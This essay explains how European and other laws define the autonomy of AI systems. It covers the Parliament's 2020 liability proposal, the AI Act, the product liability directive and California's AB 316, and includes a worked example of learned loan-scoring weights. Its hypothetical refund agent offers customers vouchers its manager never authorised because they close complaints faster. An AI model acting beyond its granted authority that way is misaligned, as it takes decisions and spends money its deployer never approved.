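# How laws define the autonomy of AI systems: acting beyond instructions while tied to a developer's goal

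## Why laws define the autonomy of machines

Lawyers and engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it does at least part of its work without a person deciding each action. In recent years, legislators have included the word in the opening definitions of laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Parliament (2020), in a proposal on liability for damage, called an AI system autonomous if it uses pre-determined instructions "without being limited to such instructions" while its behaviour stays tied to the goal its developer gave it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024, refers instead to some independence from human involvement. The two definitions cover different sets of machines, and legal duties depend on which machines are covered.

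The word "autonomy" matters to lawmakers because so much existing law assumes a human actor. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, points to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", and to jurisdictions that define a ship as a manned vessel. Without a person in that role, such rules have no one to apply to. The resulting problem depends on the machine. Driverless cars mostly raise the problem of managing risk. With weapons, people ask whether a machine should ever make the decision to use them. When a public authority uses an algorithm to decide claims, they ask whether the decision is legitimate. Chesterman objects that people routinely call all of these systems autonomous but seldom ask what they mean by it.

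### What the definition is for

A definition of autonomy can do three different jobs in a law.

A law's definition of autonomy can decide whether the law applies at all. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems cover only software that meets the Act's definition of one, which requires some independence of action. The maker of a program without that independence has no duties under those rules, however much damage a mistake in the program could do. The Commission expects that the vast majority of systems that do meet the definition will also face no requirements, because the Act reserves its duties for riskier systems. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means.

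How autonomous a system is can also help determine how strict a duty is. In the Parliament's proposal, whether a system posed a high risk depended on its degree of autonomy, how severe and likely the harm could be, and the setting in which people used the system. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) similarly reason that software that merely runs through a predefined workflow may need very little oversight, while software that acts independently may need rigorous safety checks and monitoring.

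Finally, defining autonomy can help settle who is liable for harm. Under the Parliament's proposal, a company sued for damage cannot escape liability by arguing that the machine acted by itself, outside anybody's control, whether or not the system is high-risk. AI systems have no legal personality under the proposal, even if they are called autonomous, and a person or company still has to pay. By contrast, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system closely resembles the one in the AI Act, explains in *What is AI?* that it deliberately left liability out because responsibility for harmful effects ultimately rests with humans.

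Each purpose requires different wording. A threshold needs a line that a company's lawyer can identify. A duty that becomes stricter by degrees needs a scale rather than a yes-or-no test. A rule about who pays probably works best if nobody has to measure autonomy. The Parliament's rule comes close to that, because the machine's autonomy is no excuse, whatever its degree.

### Automation, autonomy and two kinds of independence

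Many machines that work unattended are not called autonomous, so a definition has to distinguish the ones that are. Chesterman starts with cruise control, which is automation because the driver supervises it and stays in active control while it holds the car's speed. An autonomous vehicle can make decisions without input from a driver, and may not have a driver at all.

That test concerns supervision, whereas *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry by the Bavarian research institute for digital transformation (bidt), draws the line at the complexity of the task. Airbags and fire alarms have long acted without human control, but autonomous systems, according to bidt, handle tasks so complex that engineers can no longer explicitly program the right behaviour for every situation the machine might meet. As a result, even the developers cannot always predict what the system will do.

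These tests can give opposite results for the same machine. An airbag is autonomous under a test of supervision because no driver approves its inflation, unless one insists that an airbag takes no "decision". It is not autonomous under a test of programming, since its engineers fixed in advance what makes it inflate. The disagreement comes from two ideas that appear throughout the laws on AI.

*Independence from instructions* means that rules written by people do not fully determine what the system does. Part of its behaviour comes from other sources, such as patterns in its training data or a plan it works out while running. The Parliament based its 2020 definition on this idea.

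*Independence from human involvement* means that the system acts without a person controlling, approving or watching each step. It depends on how people set up and oversee the machine, so even a machine that runs entirely on hand-written rules can have a great deal of it. The AI Act defines autonomy in these terms.

Some definitions of autonomy require both kinds of independence. An expert forum of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, called a system autonomous only if it reached a predetermined goal "without human control or detailed programming", as bidt reports. But a system can easily have one without the other. An airbag deploys without human control, but its response is programmed in detail. A translation program that learned from millions of texts works without detailed programming, but it is still under human control if an editor checks every sentence before printing.

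People can also add or remove human involvement without changing the machine. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, distinguish a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to take care of itself, from its self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Failure would have been very expensive, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly treat an AI agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capabilities.

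Bradshaw and colleagues call "autonomous system" a misnomer because, they argue, autonomy is always relative to a task and a setting. A household thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed at its one task, but a typical one would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The objection has some force for lawmakers, since a definition that applies to "the system" is of little use until someone also specifies what the system is doing and where.

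### Instructions, objectives and self-government

An instruction specifies what a machine does at a given step, and an objective is the result it works towards. In the OECD's example, a driving system has the instruction "If the traffic light is red, stop". The objective behind it is to avoid accidents, which the designer had in mind but never wrote into the code. Developers can also encode the objective as a quantity to maximise and leave the steps to training. Or the objective may lie in the training data, as with a language model that learns to imitate human writing, and then even the engineers may not know every objective the system has learned. So a system can be free of instructions and still have a firm objective, which is the combination the Parliament's definition describes.

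In philosophy, a being whose aims come from someone else is barely autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. In Kant's moral philosophy, it is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, and other people owe us respect because we have it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems are autonomous in any such sense, partly because the systems operate within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. The Parliament's text includes nearly the same fact, behaviour constrained by a goal the developer gave, in what "autonomous" means. The two positions do not contradict each other because they use the word in different senses. Chia, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI*,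 propose calling these Person Autonomy and Machine Autonomy, so that a court or legislator deciding how to treat an AI system does not confuse them.

One technical definition comes much closer to self-government than anything in the laws. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 calls a system autonomous if it can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. As bidt notes, this contradicts several other technical definitions, in which people set the goal.

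One might also ask whether lawmakers should worry about machine autonomy at all. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, argues that a system does not threaten people's self-government merely by running without supervision. Asking a friend to do the shopping does not reduce a person's autonomy, and neither does handing a task to software, so long as the choice is voluntary and informed. An automated loan decision can badly narrow an applicant's options, but the damage comes from how and where the lender uses the system. According to the bidt glossary, when a machine kills somebody, the relatives will hardly care whether its makers programmed it explicitly. These arguments are a problem for any law that uses autonomy as its threshold. Perhaps the best defence of such a law is practical, since behaviour that nobody wrote down is harder to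 predict and to trace back to a human decision, and a mistake that no person sees is harder to catch.

### Three systems for testing the definitions

Three imaginary systems make these distinctions easier to apply.

The benefits calculator belongs to a welfare office, whose officials wrote all of its rules by hand. For example, a household with two children and an income below a certain sum receives a set amount per month. The program reads the application, applies the rules in order and calculates the payment. Anyone who followed the same rules would get the same figure. But the program can process thousands of applications overnight and send out the payments without supervision, and one wrong rule would then hurt many families at once.

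The loan-scoring model belongs to a bank. Engineers gave a learning program the records of past loans, each with a label saying whether the customer repaid. From these the program derived a mapping from an applicant's details to a probability of default, which it now applies to people it has no record of. This is supervised learning, the method behind many spam filters. Nobody at the bank wrote a rule saying how much a recent change of address should count. The bank may show the score to a loan officer as a recommendation or let it trigger the refusal directly, and the model is identical in both cases. (The choice of technique has legal consequences. The Commission's guidelines mention linear and logistic regression among the well-established methods whose use can leave a system outside the AI Act, so it is simplest to imagine a more complicated model, such as a large neural network.)

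Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an AI agent to clear the backlog of customer refunds by Friday and gives it access to the order database, the mailbox and the payment account. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. There is no agreed definition, and *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, cites an OECD report from February 2026 that lists around ten. The shop's agent runs on a language model. It reads a complaint about a broken lamp, looks up the order, asks the customer for a photograph and pays the refund. It might also start offering vouchers, which the manager never mentioned, because a voucher closes a complaint sooner.

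### Who builds, who uses and who watches

The developer is whoever builds the system, though the Parliament's 2020 definition uses the word without defining it. The AI Act mostly uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces their definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. The provider also states the system's intended purpose, which is the use it is meant for. This can differ from the system's objective. For example, the loan model's objective is to predict defaults accurately, but its intended purpose might be to help staff decide on small consumer loans.

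If a software firm sells the refund agent under its own brand, the firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

The meaning of "operator" changes from text to text. In the Parliament's proposal, an operator is someone who exercises a degree of control over the risk of running the system, roughly as a car's owner does. The shop would be the frontend operator, because it has some control over that risk and benefits from the system's operation. The software firm could be a backend operator if it continuously defines the agent's features and supplies data and essential support. In the AI Act, "operator" covers six roles: provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor and authorised representative.

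Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop a system. At the shop, an employee might approve each refund before the money goes out, which engineers call having a human in the loop. The employee might instead watch the refunds go out, ready to stop the agent (on the loop), or play no part while the agent runs (off the loop).

A person's presence does little to guarantee that a machine is supervised. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to step in if needed, but the system could not alert the driver, and police concluded that the driver had most likely been streaming a television show. The car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but the emergency braking function was off to avoid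 erratic behaviour. The driver braked only after the collision. Chesterman, who recounts the case, doubts that people with their hands off the wheel can stay attentive long enough to serve as a backup, and reports that several carmakers planned to skip the kind of automation that depends on their doing so.

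## The European Parliament's 2020 definition and the liability rules it served

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a law on who pays when an AI system causes harm. The figures come from Parltrack, which collects the Parliament's records. The Parliament attached a complete draft regulation of fifteen articles, which defines "autonomous" in Article 3(b). Only the Commission could have turned the draft into a formal proposal, and it took a different approach, so no court has applied the definition. The definition is still worth studying because it defines autonomy by what a system does with its instructions, which later AI laws mostly avoid.

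### Article 3(b), clause by clause

Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, an autonomous system "operates by interpreting certain input". This condition excludes almost no system, since the benefits calculator reads an application form, the loan model reads an applicant's details, and the refund agent reads complaints.

Under the definition, an autonomous system also operates "by using a set of pre-determined instructions". Read literally, this wording excludes any system that uses no instructions, but no such software exists. Even a neural network runs on code that engineers wrote to specify which numbers the processor multiplies and in what order.

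The next words are "without being limited to such instructions", and they are the only ones that separate an autonomous system from any other program. The benefits calculator fails here because officials wrote every rule it applies. The loan model presumably passes, since the importance it gives to a recent change of address comes from old loan records. The refund agent passes most easily, having come up with vouchers that the manager never mentioned. (All of this assumes that the numbers inside a trained model are not themselves "instructions", which somebody could dispute.)

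Finally, the system is autonomous "despite" its behaviour being limited by its goal and the developer's other design choices, and "targeted at" reaching that goal. "Despite" suggests a concession that a machine can count as autonomous even though people set its goal. It is less clear whether the clause is also a condition that a system has to meet.

Article 3(b) does not address supervision. Under its definition, a model that scores loan applications is equally autonomous whether a loan officer checks every score before the bank acts on it or the bank sends out refusals automatically.

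### From "without needing to follow" to "without being limited to"

The first version defined autonomy differently. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through committee. His draft of 4 May, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), called a system autonomous if it perceives input and operates "without needing to follow a set of pre-determined instructions".

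No software would have counted as autonomous under a strict reading of that wording, because all software follows instructions. A bank's engineer could have testified truthfully that the loan model follows its code exactly every time it computes a score.

Hard limits would also have caused trouble under Voss's draft. Suppose the shop forbids its refund agent to pay out more than 200 euros without asking. Because the agent needs to follow that rule, the shop could have argued that the agent was not autonomous, however freely it handled smaller refunds. This argument fails under the adopted wording, because the agent uses the rule but is not limited to it.

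The Parliament conceded that autonomous software has instructions like any other software, and that its autonomy lies in whatever it does beyond them. The adopted text sets no minimum for how much of the behaviour must come from outside the instructions, so a spam filter with a thousand hand-written rules and a single threshold learned from data meets this condition, strictly speaking.

Committee members proposed amendments at the end of May 2020. The only one to the definition of "autonomous" recorded on Parltrack is apparently number 274, from Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens. It would have replaced "without needing to follow" with "going beyond" and added that the behaviour is "targeted at" the goal. It would also have required the system to act "on its owner's behalf but without any interference from that ownership entity".

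| | Voss's draft | Lagodinsky's amendment | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "perceiving" it | "perceiving" it | "interpreting" it |
| Instructions | "without needing to follow" them | "going beyond" them | "using" them, "without being limited to" them |
| Goal | behaviour "constrained by" it | "constrained by and targeted at" it | "constrained by, and targeted at" it |
| Human involvement | no condition | no "interference" from the owner | no condition |

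The committee left out the words about the owner, which would have added independence from human involvement to the definition. Under that wording, the loan model would probably not have counted as autonomous when a loan officer had to confirm its score. The words would have fitted badly with the rest of the proposal, which holds operators liable because they have some control over the machine. That may be why the committee left them out, but this is a guess.

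Neither Voss nor Lagodinsky wrote "without being limited to". The phrase probably comes from a compromise between the party groups. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*, the committee approved compromise amendments in the same week that it adopted the report, a few weeks before the full Parliament voted. The phrase is close in meaning to Lagodinsky's "going beyond" but a little weaker, because a system can be free to go beyond its instructions without always doing so.

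### A circle between two definitions

Article 3(a) defines an AI system as one that takes action "with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals". Article 3(b) defines "autonomous" as "an AI-system that operates by" doing various things. The definitions are circular, because deciding whether the benefits calculator is an AI system requires knowing whether it is autonomous, which in turn requires knowing whether it is an AI system.

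One way to avoid the circular definition is to read "AI-system" in Article 3(b) as simply "system". But every AI system would then be autonomous, making "autonomously" redundant in the next definition's phrase "an autonomously operating AI-system".

Alternatively, "autonomy" in Article 3(a) could have its everyday meaning, something like working without a person at each step, while the technical meaning applies only to "autonomous". Some AI systems would then not be autonomous. The members seem to have had this in mind, because they wanted strict liability for "high-risk autonomous AI-systems", where "autonomous" would be redundant if it described every AI system. They also stated that AI systems include "simple statistics", a phrase that Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2020/2014(INL)* traces to Svenja Hahn, a liberal member. A program that calculates an average only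 follows its formula, so it could hardly be autonomous under Article 3(b). But this reading gives "autonomy" and "autonomous" different meanings in neighbouring lines of the same article.

The definitions are also inconsistent about whether autonomy comes in degrees. An AI system must have "some degree" of it, but under Article 3(b) a system is either autonomous or not. The definition of high risk that follows refers to a "degree of autonomy of decision-making" without providing a scale. The definitions of "AI system" and "autonomous" were already circular in the draft, and the committee reworded both without fixing this.

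### Where the wording came from and where it went

The Parliament had already defined a robot's autonomy in its resolution on robotics of 16 February 2017, as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. That definition is much closer to independence from human involvement than the 2020 one. The same resolution asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

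By 2020 the members had dropped both ideas. Voss called any discussion of legal personality for AI "obsolete", because most AI systems do rather trivial work and are far from the conscious robots of films. His position fits a definition in which the machine always works towards a goal that somebody gave it, since people are less tempted to hold a machine responsible when a human set its goal.

Much of the rest came from expert groups. The words "with some degree of autonomy" come from a definition in a Commission communication of April 2018. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI started from that definition in April 2019, then wrote its own, which describes systems that, "given a complex goal", perceive their environment and decide on the best action. The group's definition does not use the word "autonomy", but the draft's "perceiving" and "the goal it was given" seem to derive from it.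 In November 2019, a separate group of liability experts recommended that operators should pay for certain kinds of harm regardless of fault, and distinguished frontend from backend operators.

The Parliament was working on other AI resolutions at the time, and their definitions did not match. Digital Watch's *AI features in European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee discussions* lists this inconsistency among the contentious points in the committee's debates. The members fixed it by using the same sentence in each resolution. The resolution on the ethics of AI, also adopted on 20 October 2020, repeats the wording almost exactly, but it defines the noun "autonomy" as "an AI-system that operates by" interpreting input. This is not quite right, because it makes autonomy a kind of system when it is a property of systems.

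The resolution of 20 January 2021 on military and civil uses of AI also adopted this definition, which is an odd fit for weapons, where people mostly worry about whether a human controls the decision to fire. Article 3(b) does not address that, so the members had to demand meaningful human control separately.

### What the definition did in the liability rules

Suppose a self-steering street sweeper run by a city breaks a pedestrian's ankle. The pedestrian has no contract with the city and probably did not know the sweeper was steering itself. Under ordinary fault-based law, the pedestrian would have to prove that somebody at the city was careless. Voss saw this as the gap in existing law, because many such claims would fail for lack of proof.

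The proposal filled the gap in one of two ways, depending on whether the sweeper was a high-risk system. Article 3(c) defines "high risk" as a significant potential "in an autonomously operating AI-system" to cause random harm that "goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Several factors, including the degree of autonomy, determine how significant that potential is. So the test uses autonomy twice, first as a requirement and then as a factor that makes the potential for harm more significant.

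Committee amendments added both the second mention of autonomy and the phrase about expectations. Voss's draft required harm that was "impossible to predict in advance", which is a very high bar, since anyone can predict that a street sweeper may hit somebody, even if nobody knows whom or when. Lagodinsky proposed "difficult to predict" and added the degree of autonomy to the factors. The wording about reasonable expectations came from Hahn, who tied it to the system's "intended use", a phrase the final text omits.

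Article 4 makes operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, which means they must pay for harm even if they prove they did nothing wrong. Only force majeure, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake, excuses them, although the victim's own contribution to the accident can reduce the sum. In return, compensation is capped at two million euros for death or injury and one million for damage to property and some economic losses. Voss had proposed caps of ten million and two million. Operators would also have had to take out insurance.

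For all other AI systems, Article 8 keeps liability based on fault but presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can rebut the presumption in two ways. One is to prove that somebody activated the system without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable precautions. The other is to prove due diligence, and here the city would have to show that it did four things:

- chose a suitable machine for the job
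- put it into operation properly
- monitored what it did
- regularly installed all available updates

Voss had listed these steps too, but Lagodinsky added the requirement to perform "all" of them, so a city that installed every update but never checked the sweeper's behaviour would lose its case. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) adds that courts should presume that the operator took due care during operation if it "actually and regularly monitored" the system and told the manufacturer about irregularities.

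This is the closest the proposal comes to requiring human oversight. Surprisingly, the legal incentive to monitor applies to ordinary systems, whose operators can use monitoring as a defence in court. Monitoring a high-risk system may prevent an accident, but it doesn't change who pays if one happens. The AI Act later did roughly the reverse and attached its oversight duties to high-risk systems.

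Under both articles, operators cannot defend themselves by arguing that the machine acted by itself, but the operator of an ordinary system can still prove that it took care. A sweeper's operator, for example, could not rely on the argument that the sweeper decided to turn left, but could show that it had done all four things on the list. The European Parliament also added that running an autonomous system should not be enough on its own for a claim to succeed.

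### The list that disappeared

Whether the city falls under Article 4 or Article 8 depends on a list. All high-risk systems had to appear in an annex, which the Commission would review at least every six months. Voss had filled it with five entries:

| System | Sector |
|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft | Transportation |
| Vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5 | Transportation |
| Autonomous traffic management systems | Transportation |
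| Autonomous robots | Assistance |
| Autonomous devices for cleaning public places | Assistance |

Vehicles at levels 4 and 5 drive themselves without needing a person as backup, at least in some conditions. The street sweeper was therefore high-risk under the draft, and the city would have paid for the ankle injury.

Lagodinsky, the Greens' member, proposed deleting the list and having the Commission develop the criteria and categories in consultation with supervisory authorities, researchers and others. The Parliament kept the idea of an exhaustive annex but removed its contents, leaving only three dots in square brackets in the adopted text. If the regulation had entered into force in that form, no system would have been high-risk on the first day, and the city could have tried to prove due diligence. The resolution recommends strict liability for a system that has repeatedly caused serious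 harm and that the Commission has not yet assessed, but no article of the draft regulation contains such a rule.

Because of the annex, a judge in a strict liability dispute would mostly have checked whether the machine was on the list. The Commission would have applied the definition of autonomy in Article 3(b) when deciding what to add to the list or delete from it, because it had to "take full account" of the criteria for high risk. Judges would have had to consider autonomy mainly when a defendant denied that its software was an AI system at all, as the operator of the benefits calculator might. If the calculator only follows its rules, it arguably lacks even "some degree of autonomy", and families who lost money because of a wrong rule could not have relied on the presumption of fault.

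Evelyne Gebhardt, who followed the file for the Social Democrats, wanted to abolish the distinction between risk classes. In an amendment recorded by Parltrack, Gebhardt argued that a risk-based approach makes no sense once damage has occurred, since by then "the product has proven to be a risk product". A supposedly low-risk application can also do severe harm. Gebhardt therefore proposed to delete the definition of high risk and let every victim claim first against the frontend operator, on the basis of fault, and then against the backend operator. The backend operator would be strictly liable if the frontend operator had done nothing wrong. Under this plan, nobody would have had to measure autonomy. But the victim of a minor error in a harmless app would get the same strict claim as the victim of a runaway vehicle, which may be more than lawmakers want to impose on small software firms.

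### Wagner's objections

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, criticised the proposal in a chapter of the book *Law by Algorithm* (2021). Wagner (2022) refers to that critique in an article on the Commission's later proposals. Two of his objections concern autonomy and control.

Wagner objects that autonomy has no bearing on the level of risk. A chess program that taught itself to play goes far beyond its instructions but endangers nobody, while a chainsaw is dangerous without any autonomy. The benefits calculator can hurt thousands of families in one night while following every rule. Even Voss's list supports Wagner's objection. Its first entry uses the definition of "unmanned aircraft" from EU aviation law, which includes drones that a person on the ground pilots by remote control. Those drones are dangerous even without autonomy because they are heavy and fly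 over people.

The best reply is that autonomy can make fault harder to prove. According to the proposal's recitals, the opacity and autonomy of some systems could make it very difficult to trace a particular action to a particular human decision. A pedestrian who sues over an ordinary sweeper can point to the driver, but if the sweeper steers itself, there may be no single decision to identify, and the city and the manufacturer hold the relevant evidence. This is a reason to relieve the victim of having to prove fault, whether or not autonomous machines cause more accidents than others.

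The reply defends Article 8 rather well. It is less convincing for Article 3(c), which uses autonomy to measure how dangerous a system is, because fault is just as hard to prove when the system is harmless. A defender could add, with some justification, that unpredictability is itself a kind of danger, since people find it harder to protect themselves from a machine that behaves in unexpected ways. But this argument depends on unpredictability rather than autonomy, and a large hand-written program can be unpredictable too. The Parliament came close to admitting this when it noted that many AI systems are not so different from other technologies, some of which run on "even more complex software".

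Wagner also objects that the proposal makes operators pay even though manufacturers control the risk. The city chooses where and when the sweeper runs, but it cannot change how the software distinguishes an ankle from a plastic bag. If liability is supposed to make people take precautions, it should fall on whoever can take them. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, similarly found that the proposal did not conclusively clarify manufacturers' responsibility.

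The Parliament's recitals partly support this view. They state that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the effect of defining and influencing its algorithms, for example through continuous updates, and that the backend operator may have more control over the risk than the frontend operator. By that reasoning, growing autonomy moves control from the city towards the software company. Voss's draft had covered only the "deployer", who decides on the use of the system (a narrower meaning than in the AI Act). The members responded to the problem by adding backend operators to the adopted text, unless EU product liability law already covered them.

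In the proposal's defence, victims need someone they can find, and the members expected the operator to be the first visible contact in many cases. The pedestrian can read the city's name on the side of the sweeper but may not know who trained its vision system. The operator who pays does not have to bear the whole cost. If there are several operators, they are jointly liable, so the victim can claim the full sum from any of them, and they then divide it according to how much control each one had. An operator can also seek compensation from the manufacturer of a defective machine.

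This answers Wagner only to the extent that the city could recover money from the manufacturer. To do that, it would have had to prove that the sweeper was defective, and it might have struggled with the same opacity that defeated the pedestrian's claim. A large city could perhaps negotiate better terms when it buys the machine, but a café owner with one serving robot could not. Wagner seems to have the better argument about control when the harm originates in the software, and the Parliament when it comes from using a sound machine in the wrong place.

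### What became of the proposal

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives instead of the regulation the members had asked for. One covered liability for AI, and the other covered defective products in general.

The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page lists the 2020 resolution as background to the directive, but the Commission kept little of the resolution and included neither strict liability nor a list of dangerous machines. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It relied on the future AI Act to define "AI system", so the 2020 definition of autonomy had no role. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so.

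The directive on defective products did become law, as Directive 2024/2853, in October 2024. Parltrack's *Liability for defective products* records that the Parliament approved it at first reading by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for defects without proof of fault. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This is broadly the allocation of liability that Wagner had argued for.

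The directive covers machines that go beyond their instructions but does not define autonomy. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. In the street sweeper case, the pedestrian can therefore claim directly against the manufacturer, and it is no defence that nobody programmed the machine to turn left. If the sweeper has no defect and the city used it carelessly, the pedestrian must rely on national law, which in most countries requires proof of fault.

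The strict liability proposed in 2020 still has supporters. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study published in July 2025, concluded that neither of the Commission's directives dealt adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. The study calls for a dedicated strict liability regime. But it takes its concept of high risk from the AI Act, which relies on product types and listed uses, so it does not need the test in Article 3(c).

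California now has a similar ban on blaming the AI system. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute defines artificial intelligence, in words close to the OECD's, as a system that varies in its level of autonomy, but it does not define "autonomously".

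It hardly needs to, because the argument fails however autonomous the system was. The California rule covers more defendants than the Parliament's, since it includes developers with no continuing role in running the system. But it gives victims much less, because it creates no strict liability and no presumption of fault. A plaintiff must still prove every element of an ordinary claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another person or company. If the refund agent ran in California and harmed a customer, the shop and the software firm could each blame the other.

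## What it means to go beyond predetermined instructions

The Parliament's 2020 definition requires an autonomous system to go beyond its pre-determined instructions, and whether a system does so depends on what counts as an instruction. No software qualifies if every step that a processor carries out counts, but plenty of ordinary software does if an instruction is a rule that a clerk could read out to an applicant.

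### Four ways to describe one program

One can describe the bank's loan-scoring model at four levels, and the answer changes with the level.

At the level of machine code, an AI model looks much like a welfare office's benefits calculator. Both load numbers, multiply them and compare the results. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, objects to the European Commission's attempt to separate AI from other software by technique, on the grounds that their basic computing operations do not inherently differ.

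The training procedure is one level up. Engineers wrote it, and with the same records, settings and starting numbers it will in principle produce the same model every time. A lawyer for the bank could therefore argue that the engineers predetermined everything, but nobody decided on the model's weights, and usually nobody could say what they would be without running the program.

After training, the model's learned weights stay the same for every applicant. If they counted as instructions because they exist before the model scores anybody, only a system that keeps learning in use could be autonomous. The AI Act has a separate term for that ability, "adaptiveness", and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat it as optional.

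The highest level consists of rules a person could state, such as "subtract five points for each missed payment". Officials can identify every such rule in the benefits calculator. For a large neural network, perhaps nobody can state the rule, even though the weights determine it.

The Parliament's condition is useful only if one asks who or what set the rule that turns an applicant's details into a result. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) gives much the same test for the AI Act, requiring that data at least partly shape the form of the mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than developers specifying all of it in advance.

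### How training produces a rule that nobody wrote

Suppose engineers want to predict repayment from three facts about a borrower: years employed, income in units of €10,000 and the number of missed payments. They choose logistic regression, in which the program multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). They also choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from what happened. They don't choose the final weights. The weights and the constant start at zero, so at first the program gives every borrower a 50% chance of repaying.

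The program then reads old loan records. The first borrower had worked for six years, earned €40,000, missed no payments and repaid the loan. The second had worked for two years, earned €20,000, missed three payments and defaulted. For each record, the program calculates the error by subtracting its prediction from the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. It then changes each weight by a small step (here 0.1) times the error times the number that weight applies to.

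| | Years employed | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the borrower who repaid: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × fact | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Change from the borrower who defaulted: 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) × fact | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Weight after one round | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

The weight on missed payments is already negative, although no engineer wrote that missed payments are a bad sign. The program repeats these corrections over thousands of records until the corrections become tiny, and the engineers then freeze the weights. People chose the form of the sum, the loss function, the step size and the records, but the program calculated the weights from the borrowers' data.

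A neural network learns by the same kind of correction, but it may have billions of weights in many layers. Its early layers combine the raw facts into new quantities that no engineer chose or named, and later layers work with those. Anybody can see how much a missed payment counts when there are only three weights, but engineers mostly have to test a network with billions to find out.

Other kinds of training don't use labelled records. The European Commission gives the example of a language model that learns to predict the next piece of a sentence, so the right answers are already in the text. In reinforcement learning, a robot arm tries to grasp objects and adjusts its strategy according to a reward. The refund agent's language model was probably trained in both ways, which is how the agent can offer a voucher even though its code doesn't mention vouchers.

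### One loan score with two origins

A bank's finished formula for scoring loan applicants might be 2 × years employed + 3 × income in units of €10,000 − 5 × missed payments. The bank approves anyone with at least 12 points. An applicant with four years of employment, an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores 8 + 9 − 5 = 12 and receives the loan. With one more missed payment, the applicant would score 7 and the bank would refuse the loan.

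In one version, a manager chose the weights and the threshold from experience. In the other, a learning program fitted weights of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5 and a constant of 1 to past loans. The bank then multiplied the weights by ten to get readable points. The manager wanted applicants with at least a 90% predicted chance of repaying, which requires a total of about 2.2, and that works out at 12 points. (So a person still made part of the rule in the fitted version, namely how much risk the bank accepts.)

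The two versions would treat any given applicant identically, so nobody could tell them apart just by testing the running software. Yet only the fitted version goes beyond what people wrote. A law that relies on this difference depends on how the program was developed, so an inspector would have to ask for the development records.

It may seem strange for a law to distinguish between weights chosen by a manager and weights fitted to data. The refused applicant is no better off because a manager picked the number 5. The manager's experience also consists of old loans, so data shaped the weights in both versions.

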